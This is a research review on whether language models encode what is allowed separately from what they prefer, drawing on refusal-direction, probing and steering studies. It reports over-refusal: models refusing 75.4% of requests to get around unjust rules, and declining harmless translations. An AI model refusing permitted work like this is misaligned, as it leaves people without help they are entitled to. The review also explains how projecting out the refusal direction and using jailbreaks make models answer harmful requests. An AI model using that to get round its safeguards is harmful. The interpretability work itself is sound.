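# Whether language models represent what is allowed separately from what they prefer

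## What the question means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that build chat assistants train such a model further so that it helps with most requests and declines some. The trained model behaves as if it had both rules and preferences, since it refuses to do some things and fairly consistently chooses some of the things it will do over others. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have begun to ask whether the model has separate signals for its rules and its preferences or a single signal that underlies both. The answer matters for safety because if a rule is only a strong preference against doing something, a strong enough competing preference should be able to outweigh it.

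### One request, five readings

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a letter in a landlord's name, ordering a neighbour out by Friday. Five labels might fit this request. "Harmful" means that the model estimates the request could hurt someone. "Forbidden" means that a rule prohibits the act, however appealing it is; permissibility is whether a rule allows an act. "Refused" means only that the model declines. "Disliked" means that the model, offered this task and another, tends to choose the other; preference here is how strongly a model favours an option, as shown by its choices. "Unlikely" means that the model gives a low probability to the words that would fulfil the request. All five labels probably apply to the forged letter, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

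Many requests fit some labels and not others. Anthropic publishes a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, and one of its examples is an airline that instructs its customer-service assistant: "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." Discussing the weather is harmless, but this rule forbids it.

Models can also refuse to help users break rules that don't deserve to be followed. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) uses 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help getting around a rule. Except in a control group, the rule is unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a fair exception. Across 18 model configurations, models refused 75.4% of the requests where the rule didn't deserve to be followed, even when the request raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases, they addressed the reason against the rule but still declined. The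 rules applied to the users, not the models, so calling something "forbidden" is incomplete without saying which rule forbids it and for whom.

It is just as easy to find tasks that models are allowed to do but dislike. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, say 80 items or 160, and then made them do the one they had picked. The models chose the short version more often when the task was sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals than when it was inventing metaphors or crossword clues. The researchers also had models choose between questions, and used the choices to score the questions on the Elo scale used in chess. Harm alone does not explain these choices, because a high risk of harm lowered a question's score by 120 points, while obscenity lowered it by 463 and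 a truth the asker would not want to hear lowered it by 310.

A model may also refuse because it can't do the task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort refusals by the reason the model gives: a missing tool or missing knowledge, the provider's policy, the wrongness of the act, or no reason. Their distinction between policy and ethics is close to the distinction between forbidden and harmful. Most of the 16 models they tested gave ethical reasons for refusing harmful requests. This is evidence about how models explain their refusals, but the stated reason may not be the cause.

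A model may also comply with a request while preferring to leave the conversation. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models a way to end a conversation. They found that models left without having refused anything in 0 to 13% of continuations of real conversations, depending on the model and the method. These percentages are rough because, for two of the three exit methods, they could not observe refusing and leaving in the same run, so they multiplied the separate rates. Jailbreaks (prompts or manipulations that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse) lowered the refusal rate and tended to raise the rate of leaving.

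How likely a piece of text is doesn't determine whether it is allowed. A limerick in Esperanto about gutter brackets is unlikely but harmless, while an insult is a very likely next line in many angry comment threads.

The labels do not always agree in behaviour, but this does not show that the model represents them separately. A model could keep a single score of disapproval, leaving a conversation when the score passes 5 and refusing when it passes 8. It would sometimes leave without refusing, and an observer might mistake its one signal with two thresholds for two signals. A single score would be harder to reconcile with a model that also sometimes refused without leaving, although noise in the score or the thresholds could still produce some of each. Stronger evidence requires examining the model's internal states.

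### Directions, probes and interventions

A model of this kind keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the list has 4,096 entries. We write *h* for the list's values at one token and one layer. We can picture *h* as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction as a line through that space along which some property varies.

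The simplest way to find a direction is to take two groups of texts, A and B, and subtract the average state of one from that of the other:

r = mean(A) − mean(B)

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this difference in means, with 128 harmful instructions as A and 128 harmless ones as B, to find the refusal direction, whose strength controls whether a model declines. The choice of token matters. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's text. The last prompt token comes after the closing symbols of the chat template, just before the reply begins. The model has processed the whole request by either token, but it may have computed different things at each.

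A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from *h*. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where the dot product w·h measures how far the state lies along the direction *w*. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used a model's choices to score how strongly it favoured each of several thousand tasks, then trained a probe to predict those scores. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B. Because a probe could do fairly well by recognising a task's topic, they trained a second one on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents a task's content but not Gemma's attitude to it. The second probe predicted the scores less accurately.

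To find out what a direction does, researchers change it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the state:

h → h + a·r

Projecting out removes whatever part of the state lies along the direction, with *r* scaled to length one:

h → h − r(r·h)

If the state h is (3, 4) and the direction r is (1, 0), steering with a = 2 gives (5, 4) and projecting out gives (0, 4). Steering adds the same amount of r to every state, while projecting out removes however much of r each state has, leaving none. Steering therefore tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and projecting out tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

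Both tests need a comparison with random directions, because a neural network may react to almost any large disturbance. Gilg and colleagues found that a random direction of the same size had no effect on their model's choices. By contrast, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models with artificial language impairments, projecting out random directions undid 50 or 51 of 54 impairments, almost as many as the 53 undone by projecting out each impairment's own direction. Nearly all of the 53 answers counted as cured were also scrambled.

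### Four senses of "separate"

With these tools, the claim that a model represents permission and preference separately could mean at least four things. The list below orders them by strength, though a stronger meaning does not always imply a weaker one.

In the least demanding sense, a model represents the two separately if one probe can read permission and another can read preference. This is weak evidence because probes succeed too easily. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies a main limitation of the method, which is that a probe shows what information a state contains but not whether the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes beat chance on a concept the state did not contain, because it contained a correlated feature, and that their accuracy rose with the correlation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic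 Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. A late-2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still makes the same criticism of probes.

Even when a property can be both read from a model and used to steer it, the best layer for each may differ. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in a 28-layer Qwen model, layer 27 was best for reading and layer 20 was best for steering. Gilg and colleagues similarly found that steering was strongest at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32.

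In a second, geometric sense, the two representations are separate if their directions are nearly at right angles. Researchers measure this with the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space of many dimensions, a small cosine is weak evidence of independence, because almost any two directions have one. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives that the cosine between random directions in *d* dimensions is zero on average and typically about 1/√d in size. At 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or roughly 0.016. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) puts the average angle between random low-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream of about that size at 88.7 degrees. At the hidden size of Llama-3.1-70B, 99.9% of random pairs of directions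 have cosines within 0.036 of zero, according to *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025).

By the same arithmetic, a cosine of 0.2 in 4,096 dimensions is about thirteen times the typical value for random directions. Two directions with that cosine very probably share something, even though the angle between them, about 78 degrees, is close to a right angle. How much this means depends on the baseline, and the random one is only a rough guide. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that the vectors with which real models first represent their tokens are not spread evenly, and that in almost every model most of the cosines between them are positive.

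In the third, causal sense, the two signals are separate if one can steer each without changing the other's outcome. Pushing along the preference direction should change which task the model picks but not its answer to "is this allowed?", and pushing along the permission direction should change that answer but not the choice of task. This is a double dissociation, a form of argument from the study of brain damage, where one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. Both results are necessary because if only one holds, the two outcomes may depend on a single signal to which one of them is more sensitive, as in the model with the two thresholds.

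Tests for separate representations seldom show complete separation or none at all. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares the effects of turning a model's internal vectors and stretching them. At one setting, stretching cut the model's accuracy at matching verbs to subjects by 20.4% and turning cut it by only 1.6%, but turning did far more damage to general text prediction. Larger disturbances of either kind hurt both abilities, so the paper claims only a partial separation.

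Two signals can be distinct and still fail a strict double dissociation if one helps cause the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that steering along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. But steering along the harmfulness direction also produces refusals, as one would expect if a judgement of harm is among the causes of refusing.

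The most demanding sense is insulation, where changing one signal leaves the other's control of behaviour intact. Suppose two models each have a clean, steerable signal for permission, *p*, and another for preference, *q*. The first declines whenever *p* + *q* is below zero, and the second declines whenever *p* is below zero. If a forbidden act has *p* = −1 but is very attractive, with *q* = 3, the first model complies and the second declines. Both could pass every test in the first three senses if those tests cover only verdicts and choices among allowed tasks, and not cases where the signals conflict. In the first model the rule is a penalty that a strong enough preference can outweigh, and in the second it is a hard constraint.

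Perpendicular directions do not guarantee insulation either. If r and v are perpendicular, projecting out v leaves r·h unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers are nonlinear and may combine the two. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this directly with two perpendicular directions that both control refusal. Projecting out either one weakened the other in later layers. The paper therefore proposes a stricter standard, representational independence, under which removing one direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer under study. It also reports pairs of directions that come close to meeting this standard. The standard covers only how strongly a signal is present, whereas insulation also requires that the signal continue to control what the model does.

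### Why an experiment has to cross the two factors

All of this assumes that the researcher has found the right direction, and the usual way of finding one can fail badly. In a two-dimensional example, permission is the first axis and preference is the second, each running from −1 to 1. If the researcher contrasts only acts that are allowed and liked, at (1, 1), with acts that are forbidden and disliked, at (−1, −1), the difference in means is (2, 2). Scaled to length one, it is (1, 1)/√2, which weights permission and preference equally.

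This direction separates the two groups perfectly, and a researcher studying permission would call it a permission direction. It gives an act a score of (p + q)/√2, so a forbidden act that the model likes, at (−1, 1), scores zero, the same as a dull but allowed act.

| Act | Permission | Preference | Score on (1, 1)/√2 | Score on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a short story | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
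| Writing obscene abuse | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | −1 |
| Explaining fog in the airline's app | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sorting 160 names | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

More data of the same kind will not separate permission from preference, because the true permission direction (1, 0), the true preference direction (0, 1) and the mixture all score 100% on the first two rows. So does any direction whose two entries add up to more than zero, including (2, −1), which has the wrong sign for preference. Intervening on the mixture does not separate the two factors either. Steering along it raises both, and projecting it out erases both by moving (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). If the model then stops refusing, we cannot tell which loss caused the change.

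Filling all four rows equally fixes this. The average allowed act is then at (1, 0) and the average forbidden act at (−1, 0), because liked and disliked acts cancel within each group, so the difference in means points along permission alone. Sorting the same acts by preference gives (0, 1). If 90% of the examples still come from the first two rows, the difference in means for permission points along (1, 0.8), which still heavily mixes permission with preference. A regression does better because it can in principle separate the two factors once there are any examples from the other two rows, but its estimate will be unstable if the states are noisy and those examples are few.

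The results of crossing the factors could also support the single-signal view. If a model had only one scale of approval, running along (1, 1), the last two rows of the table (the forbidden act that the model likes and the allowed act that it dislikes) would have the same position on that scale, and no probe could tell them apart. If a probe does tell them apart on topics absent from its training, that is evidence against the single scale. This comparison is therefore the most important one, and a contrast of harmful with harmless requests leaves out both cases.

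These cases are also the hardest to collect. Safety training teaches models to avoid harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues' models avoided the riskier questions, so natural examples fall mostly in the first two rows. Researchers can instead hold the task fixed and change the rule, as when the airline's instruction forbids an explanation of fog but the question stays the same. They can also hold the rule fixed and change the model's preference. Gilg and colleagues did this by adding prompts such as "you adore cheese", and their probe tracked the resulting shifts in choice with a correlation of about 0.95 on the tasks concerned. With the first method, a model that obeys the rule will stop choosing the forbidden task, and a researcher who measures preference by choice will wrongly conclude that the model has come to dislike it. Preference therefore has to be measured from choices that the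 rule does not govern.

The hidden second axis can also be something less substantial than preference. In 71 of the 75 training runs behind *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of an instruction explained the instruction's score on the harm direction. The researchers stopped using that direction as a comparison for refusal.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) applies a crossed design to a related question. Half of the moral questions in its dataset cited a rule and half asked about outcomes. Within each half, the correct verdict was "acceptable" as often as "unacceptable", with 180 training examples in each of the four cells. In three models, one direction tracked the style of the question and another tracked the verdict, and each hardly varied with the other factor. Shi calls this a double dissociation. It is good evidence against a single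 axis of strictness, but it only shows what can be read from the directions. Shi also stresses that the correlation between the two sets of scores is under 0.04, but this adds little. Because the labels were balanced and each direction followed its own label so closely, the correlation in Shi's main model could not have exceeded about 0.27, whatever the model's internal structure.

The interventions gave more mixed results. Steering along the style direction moved the verdict about 2.3 times as far as steering along random directions did, so the style direction has an effect, but it also affects the verdict, which is the other factor's outcome. Wording is also a concern, because a classifier that saw only words and word pairs identified the style of the benchmark questions perfectly. In addition, the dataset was balanced overall but not within each source, so a question's source partly revealed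 its style. Projecting either direction out had almost no selective effect. Shi therefore claims that the directions are sufficient to shift a verdict, but not that the models need them.

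## The refusal direction and what it leaves open

Most work on how models decline requests starts from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their harmful instructions came from datasets used to test safety training, and included requests for a phishing scam and a guide to cheating in online exams. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and included a request for a Memorial Day speech. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, at each layer and each closing token of the chat template. They kept the resulting direction that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least.

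Adding this direction to the internal states made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B normally lists three physical benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added, it declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Refusal also depends on the direction. When the researchers removed it, the models answered harmful requests they would otherwise have declined.

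These results show that the direction controls refusal, but they don't establish what it represents. In the yoga reply, adding the direction may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous and refuse for that reason, or it may only have made the model begin a refusal and then supply the reason that usually follows. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", which appear in both cases and so can't distinguish them.

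### Harm, prohibition or declining

The contrast between harmful and harmless instructions cannot answer the question either. The models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and answered nearly all of the harmless ones. The researchers removed the exceptions from the validation set, which they used to choose among the candidate directions. The contrast therefore covers only the first two rows below.

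| Request | Harmful | Forbidden | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a phishing email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a Memorial Day speech | No | No | No |
| Translate an alarming sentence, refused by mistake | No | No | Yes |
| Write a phishing email, answered by mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explain fog in the airline's app | No | Yes | Yes |

In those two rows the three columns agree, so the difference in means could reflect any one of them or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that their directions "could represent other concepts such as 'harm' or 'danger'". Later work often has the same problem. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, builds its refusal direction from 450 harmful prompts and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca.

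The third and fourth rows come from Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They sorted prompts by whether the prompt was harmful and whether the model refused it. Comparing refused with answered prompts among only the harmless ones should remove harmfulness as a difference between the two groups. In Gemma-2-9B, the direction from this comparison had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the standard refusal direction. The same comparison among harmful prompts gave a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.47.

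The directions from the two comparisons had a cosine of about 0.28. If the model's state were just a harm signal plus a declining signal, both comparisons would cancel harm and find the same declining direction, so the cosine would be near 1. Gemma therefore seems to represent declining a harmful request rather differently from declining a harmless one, although the groups of prompts also differed in content. The harmless refusals are also a mixed group. Directions from repeated samples of them agreed less well (0.77, against 0.92 for the standard contrast), and the researchers' classifier counted some requests for clarification as refusals, including a reply that asked what kind of food a friend likes.

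A second study, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026), found more overlap. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on legitimate tasks, such as translation or sentiment analysis, involving text that sounded dangerous. The average direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. The model may have represented the text as harmful even where the task was innocent, which would help explain the higher figure. The mistaken refusals also varied by task: a refused translation was represented more like other translations than like a refused sentiment analysis.

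A probe separated mistaken refusals from warranted ones at the first layer, but Maskey and colleagues don't rely on this result because the two sets of prompts came from different sources and used different words.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues' main experiment goes beyond safety. They built 11 directions in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six of the directions come from requests that raise safety or policy concerns, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two come from requests the model cannot meet, either because it lacks the ability (to transcribe audio, for example) or because the question treats it as human. Another two come from requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. The last is labeled "over-refusal", but its refusal examples are unsafe prompts from a test that pairs them with harmless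 lookalikes, so it provides little evidence about mistaken refusals.

In Gemma, the directions formed two clusters. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and those for unsupported and indeterminate requests had a similarity of 0.80. Similarities between the clusters were often much lower, such as 0.13 between general safety and incomplete requests. Sampling noise does not explain the gaps, since directions built from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95.

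Most pairs fell between these extremes, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. That looks like evidence of a shared refusal signal, but the method would produce such values anyway. Ten of the 11 directions subtract an average taken from the same pool of ordinary, answered prompts. Let *a* and *c* be the average states for two kinds of refusal and *b* the average for the answered prompts, and suppose that the three are perpendicular and of length one. Then

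(a − b)·(c − b) = b·b = 1

Each difference has length √2, so the cosine between them is 1/2, even though *a* and *c* have nothing in common. The appropriate baseline is therefore closer to 0.5 than to zero, and the values 0.92 and 0.13 are more informative than the typical ones.

The researchers then steered the models along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together, an effect they describe as a single control knob. At the strength used for the main results, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used.

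Steering along different directions changed the reason the model gave for refusing. When Gemma was steered along the direction for unsupported requests, it cited its own limitations in every refusal the researchers classified. The direction for help with crimes produced appeals to safety or ethics in 88% of cases. One steered model, asked how to steal money from an old lady, replied that it had no body and could not interact with the physical world. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B. For two of the four directions built from inability or missing information, safety was still the most common reason, given in 48% of refusals.

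These differences could have come from the subject matter, so the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect.

The claim of a single knob needs some qualification, because the directions have little room to differ when a model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of the harmless prompts, while the hate-speech direction made it refuse all of them. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves are distinguishable at moderate strengths. One safety direction also doesn't account for every refusal. When they removed such a direction, Gemma still gave 34 to 45% of the refusals it had given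 for inability or missing information, but almost none of those for hate speech or crime.

To look for common parts, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that were most distinctive of refused prompts. They report that between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appear on all 11 lists. This is impossible, because by their own counts some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features. The common core could still be large with these lower figures, though the shared pool of answered prompts probably inflates its size for the same reason it inflates the cosines.

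The remaining features are more specific, responding for instance to harassment or to requests for images. Their labels deserve caution because they can change with the examples used to produce them. A language model labelled one feature "Commissioned public-harm communications" when given examples from all the datasets, but "Unsupported modality request" when given only examples of requests beyond the model's abilities.

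*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds a similar division within harmful requests alone. Features common to every category of harm affected refusal more than features specific to one category did.

The common part may be shallow. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke one small model's refusal direction into features and found that a single feature accounted for the direction's causal effect. That feature promotes the word "As", which usually opens the model's refusals. The analysis comes from a late layer, where we would expect features that select words, and it compares refusals with wrong answers rather than harmful requests with harmless ones. The result still shows that a direction can control refusal by controlling how the reply begins.

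### How many directions can feed one control

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* approaches the question from the other side. Its researchers did not start from the difference between two groups of prompts. They used optimisation to search for any direction that controls refusal while leaving other behaviour mostly alone. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all mixtures

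λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the *b*'s are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. Every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions, although the sampled directions became less reliable as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models.

The search also gives some evidence that the standard direction includes something unnecessary for refusal. Removing this direction, the difference in means, lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When directions found by optimisation were removed instead, the loss in accuracy was 40% smaller on average.

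The paper concludes that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, which seems to contradict the single knob. Both can be true. Suppose a model refuses whenever

s = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃)/√3

exceeds 1.5, where the three inputs are signs of illegality, danger and deception. The inputs lie on perpendicular axes, but adding one unit along any of them raises *s* by 0.58, and any mixture without negative weights also raises it. A single score therefore has a three-dimensional cone of directions that produce refusals. Removal works similarly. A request at (1, 1, 1) has a score of 1.73, so the model refuses it. Take away any one input and the score falls to 1.15, so the model complies. Each direction passes both causal tests, yet there is only one decision.

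If some of the inputs are signs of inability or missing information, the same arithmetic explains much of what Joad and colleagues found. Each direction raises the score, which produces the shared trade-off, but the inputs remain distinct and can shape the wording of the refusal. Removing the inputs for harm leaves the others in place, so the model still refuses some requests.

This is only the simplest account that fits. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that removing several independent directions together had more effect than removing one, and treats this as evidence of separate mechanisms. But the result would be the same if the directions were inputs that add up to one score. The paper also notes as a limitation that its search trained every direction towards the same target replies. This favours directions with a common outcome. The experiments so far do not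 distinguish several decisions from several inputs to one decision.

### Why a control for declining is not a rule

If refusal works roughly like this, a high score cannot mean "forbidden", because a request with a missing attachment can also raise the score, and no rule forbids such a request. Several other signals appear to influence the same mechanism. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction produces refusals, and so can changes along the preference vector, the direction that Gilg and colleagues' probe learned from a model's choices.

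A model's moral verdicts are a better candidate than refusal for a representation of what is allowed, and the two seem at least partly separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the directions for refusal and moral judgement at the point where the model is about to reply, and reports cosine similarities of 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. These low values rule out only a strong link, because the model's states at that point vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions can have a cosine similarity of 0.4.

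The interventions are more informative, and their results differ between the two models. Removing the refusal direction barely changed OLMo-3's accuracy on moral questions, which went from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama-3.1 accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson also took matched requests and swapped only the part of the model's state that carries moral content. In OLMo-3 this reproduced 66% of the effect that swapping the whole state had on moral judgement, but only 24% of its effect on refusal, though 42 pairs of requests were too few to establish that gap firmly. In Llama-3.1 the figures were 79% and 85%. Refusals apparently draw on much of the same moral content as moral judgements in Llama-3.1, and on less of it in OLMo-3.

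Judging an act wrong is different from judging that a rule forbids it. For example, explaining fog in the airline's app is forbidden but not wrong. None of these experiments includes such a case. The closest is Joad and colleagues' category of unqualified professional advice, where policy is a large part of the objection. The direction for this category had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction for help with crimes, and when Gemma was steered along the advice direction, its refusals all cited safety or ethics. But bad legal or medical advice can also hurt people, so this category doesn't separate harm from prohibition.

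## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

When a model mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, researchers can test whether an internal signal follows harm or refusal. Arditi and colleagues removed such cases when choosing their refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues focused on them, using the chat models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

They also read each model's state at both the last instruction token and the last prompt token, while earlier work had usually read only the latter. They did this because the models refused far fewer harmful requests when they deleted the chat template symbols that follow the instruction. Those symbols are the same for every request, so their effect suggests that, at least in some cases, a model forms its refusal while processing them. This evidence is only suggestive, because deleting the symbols also puts the prompt in an unfamiliar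 format.

### Four groups at two tokens

The researchers sorted requests without jailbreak wording into four groups, by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it accepted served as reference clusters. At each layer, the researchers measured which cluster the other two groups were closer to.

| Exceptional group | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
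|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, the exceptions (harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused) clustered with requests of the same harmfulness. At the last prompt token, they clustered with requests the model had treated the same way. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, which for Llama 2 were all the closing symbols and the three tokens before them. The last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of exception clustered by harmfulness in every model.

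Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the last column of the table, which is that the model may have misclassified the exceptions. If it classifies a harmful request as harmless, it will accept the request, and its state will resemble the states for harmless requests even if that state represents only harm. A few tokens earlier, the state for the same request clusters with those for harmful requests, which makes this explanation less likely. Still, a model could revise its estimate of harm between the two tokens, and clustering alone can't rule that out.

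To compare the two tokens request by request, the researchers turned cluster membership into scores, which they call beliefs. If *h* is the model's state, *m₁* the average state for refused harmful requests and *m₀* the average for accepted harmless ones, the basic quantity is

cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀)

The score is a state's cosine similarity to the average for refused harmful requests minus its cosine similarity to the average for accepted harmless ones, so similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of 0.2. A positive score means the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. The score is called the harmfulness belief at the last instruction token and the refusal belief at the last prompt token. Both use the same two reference groups, in which harm and refusal always go together. The only basis for the different names is therefore which group the accepted harmful requests and refused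 harmless requests were closer to at each token.

The models' harmfulness belief and refusal belief were not always correlated. The models refused some harmless requests even though their harmfulness belief was low, and accepted some harmful requests even though it was high. For jailbreak prompts, the refusal belief was mostly negative, but the harmfulness belief stayed high for some of them.

These comparisons depend on a dataset's labels for what counts as harmful. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found a way to reduce that dependence by comparing 15 models with one another. For any two models, A and B, they took the requests that exactly one of them refused. Let p(A) be the probability that a score read from A ranks a request that A refused above one that A answered, and define p(B) likewise. Their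 statistic is

Π = p(A) + p(B) − 1

If the score depends only on the request and is the same for both models, Π is zero. B answered every request that A refused, so a score that gets A's decisions right 70% of the time gets B's right 30% of the time. If each model's score follows its own decisions, Π is positive. For comparison, the probability that a model's reply begins with a refusing word gives a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

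Mishra and colleagues found the same split as Zhao and colleagues. Readings at the last instruction token were largely independent of each model's own decision, while readings at the last prompt token followed it. They also ran a regression on reworded requests, holding fixed the harm label and the number of other models that refused. A rise of one standard deviation in the harm score at the last instruction token was associated with about 1.4 times the odds of refusal, compared with about 1.9 times for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier that never sees the model's internal states. The harm score thus had no special link to the decisions of the model it came from. The paper acknowledges that Π would also be zero if all 15 models shared a plan to refuse.

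The harmfulness and refusal directions also differ. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only around 0.1, though that is at least six times the typical value for random directions in a model of that size. Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

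Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token. Adding it to the states for harmless requests made all three models refuse them, just as adding the refusal direction did. The researchers therefore couldn't show that the two directions do different things by counting refusals, and needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to opposite replies.

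The researchers used the reply inversion test. The prompt describes what a user wants and then asks: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." A model normally responds to a harmful request with words of refusal and to a harmless one with words of agreement. In this test, the correct answer about a harmful request is "Certainly", a word of agreement. The researchers then steered the model and recorded which word it chose.

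| What the user wants to make | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A cake | None | No |
| A cake | Add harmfulness | Certainly |
| A cake | Add refusal | No |
| A bomb | None | Certainly |
| A bomb | Subtract harmfulness | No |
| A bomb | Add refusal | No |

On harmless requests, the refusal direction generally did not change the model's original answer of "No", and Zhao and colleagues concluded that this direction mostly carries a shallow signal to refuse.

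### "No" is also a refusing word

The researchers posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, where a reader, jamies, noticed a problem with the third row. In this test, "refusal rate" meant how often the model answered "No", but answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. The reader argued that if adding the refusal direction produced "No", the direction was "failing to elicit an actual refusal", which might undermine the claim that it mediates refusal at all.

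Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the figure showed the rate of "No". They replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. They hypothesised that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse with certain words, and that the direction mostly encodes the signal to produce those words. They left open whether a model also has a higher-level concept of declining. Jamies then asked what would happen if the prompt did not demand one of the two words. They expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No".

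The reply is reasonable, but if the refusal direction promotes "No", then "No" about the cake isn't evidence that the judgement of harm stayed the same. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The steering more likely pushed the model towards the word "No" than made it see bomb-making as harmless.

The test could miss a small effect of the refusal direction on the model's estimate of harm. Let *H* be that estimate and *N* the push towards refusing words, and suppose the model says "Certainly" when *H* − *N* is above zero and "No" otherwise. The cake starts with *H* = −2, the bomb with *H* = 2, and *N* is zero for both. Adding the refusal direction raises *N* by 3, which gives totals of −5 for the cake and −1 for the bomb, so the model says "No" to both. If the same steering also raised *H* by 0.5, the totals would be −4.5 and −0.5, and both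 answers would still be "No".

Asking whether the request is safe would help, because "No" would then mean that it is harmful. A direction that only promotes "No" would make the model call cake-baking harmful, while one that let the model answer according to the question's meaning would not. Replacing the two answer words with arbitrary letters would be even better.

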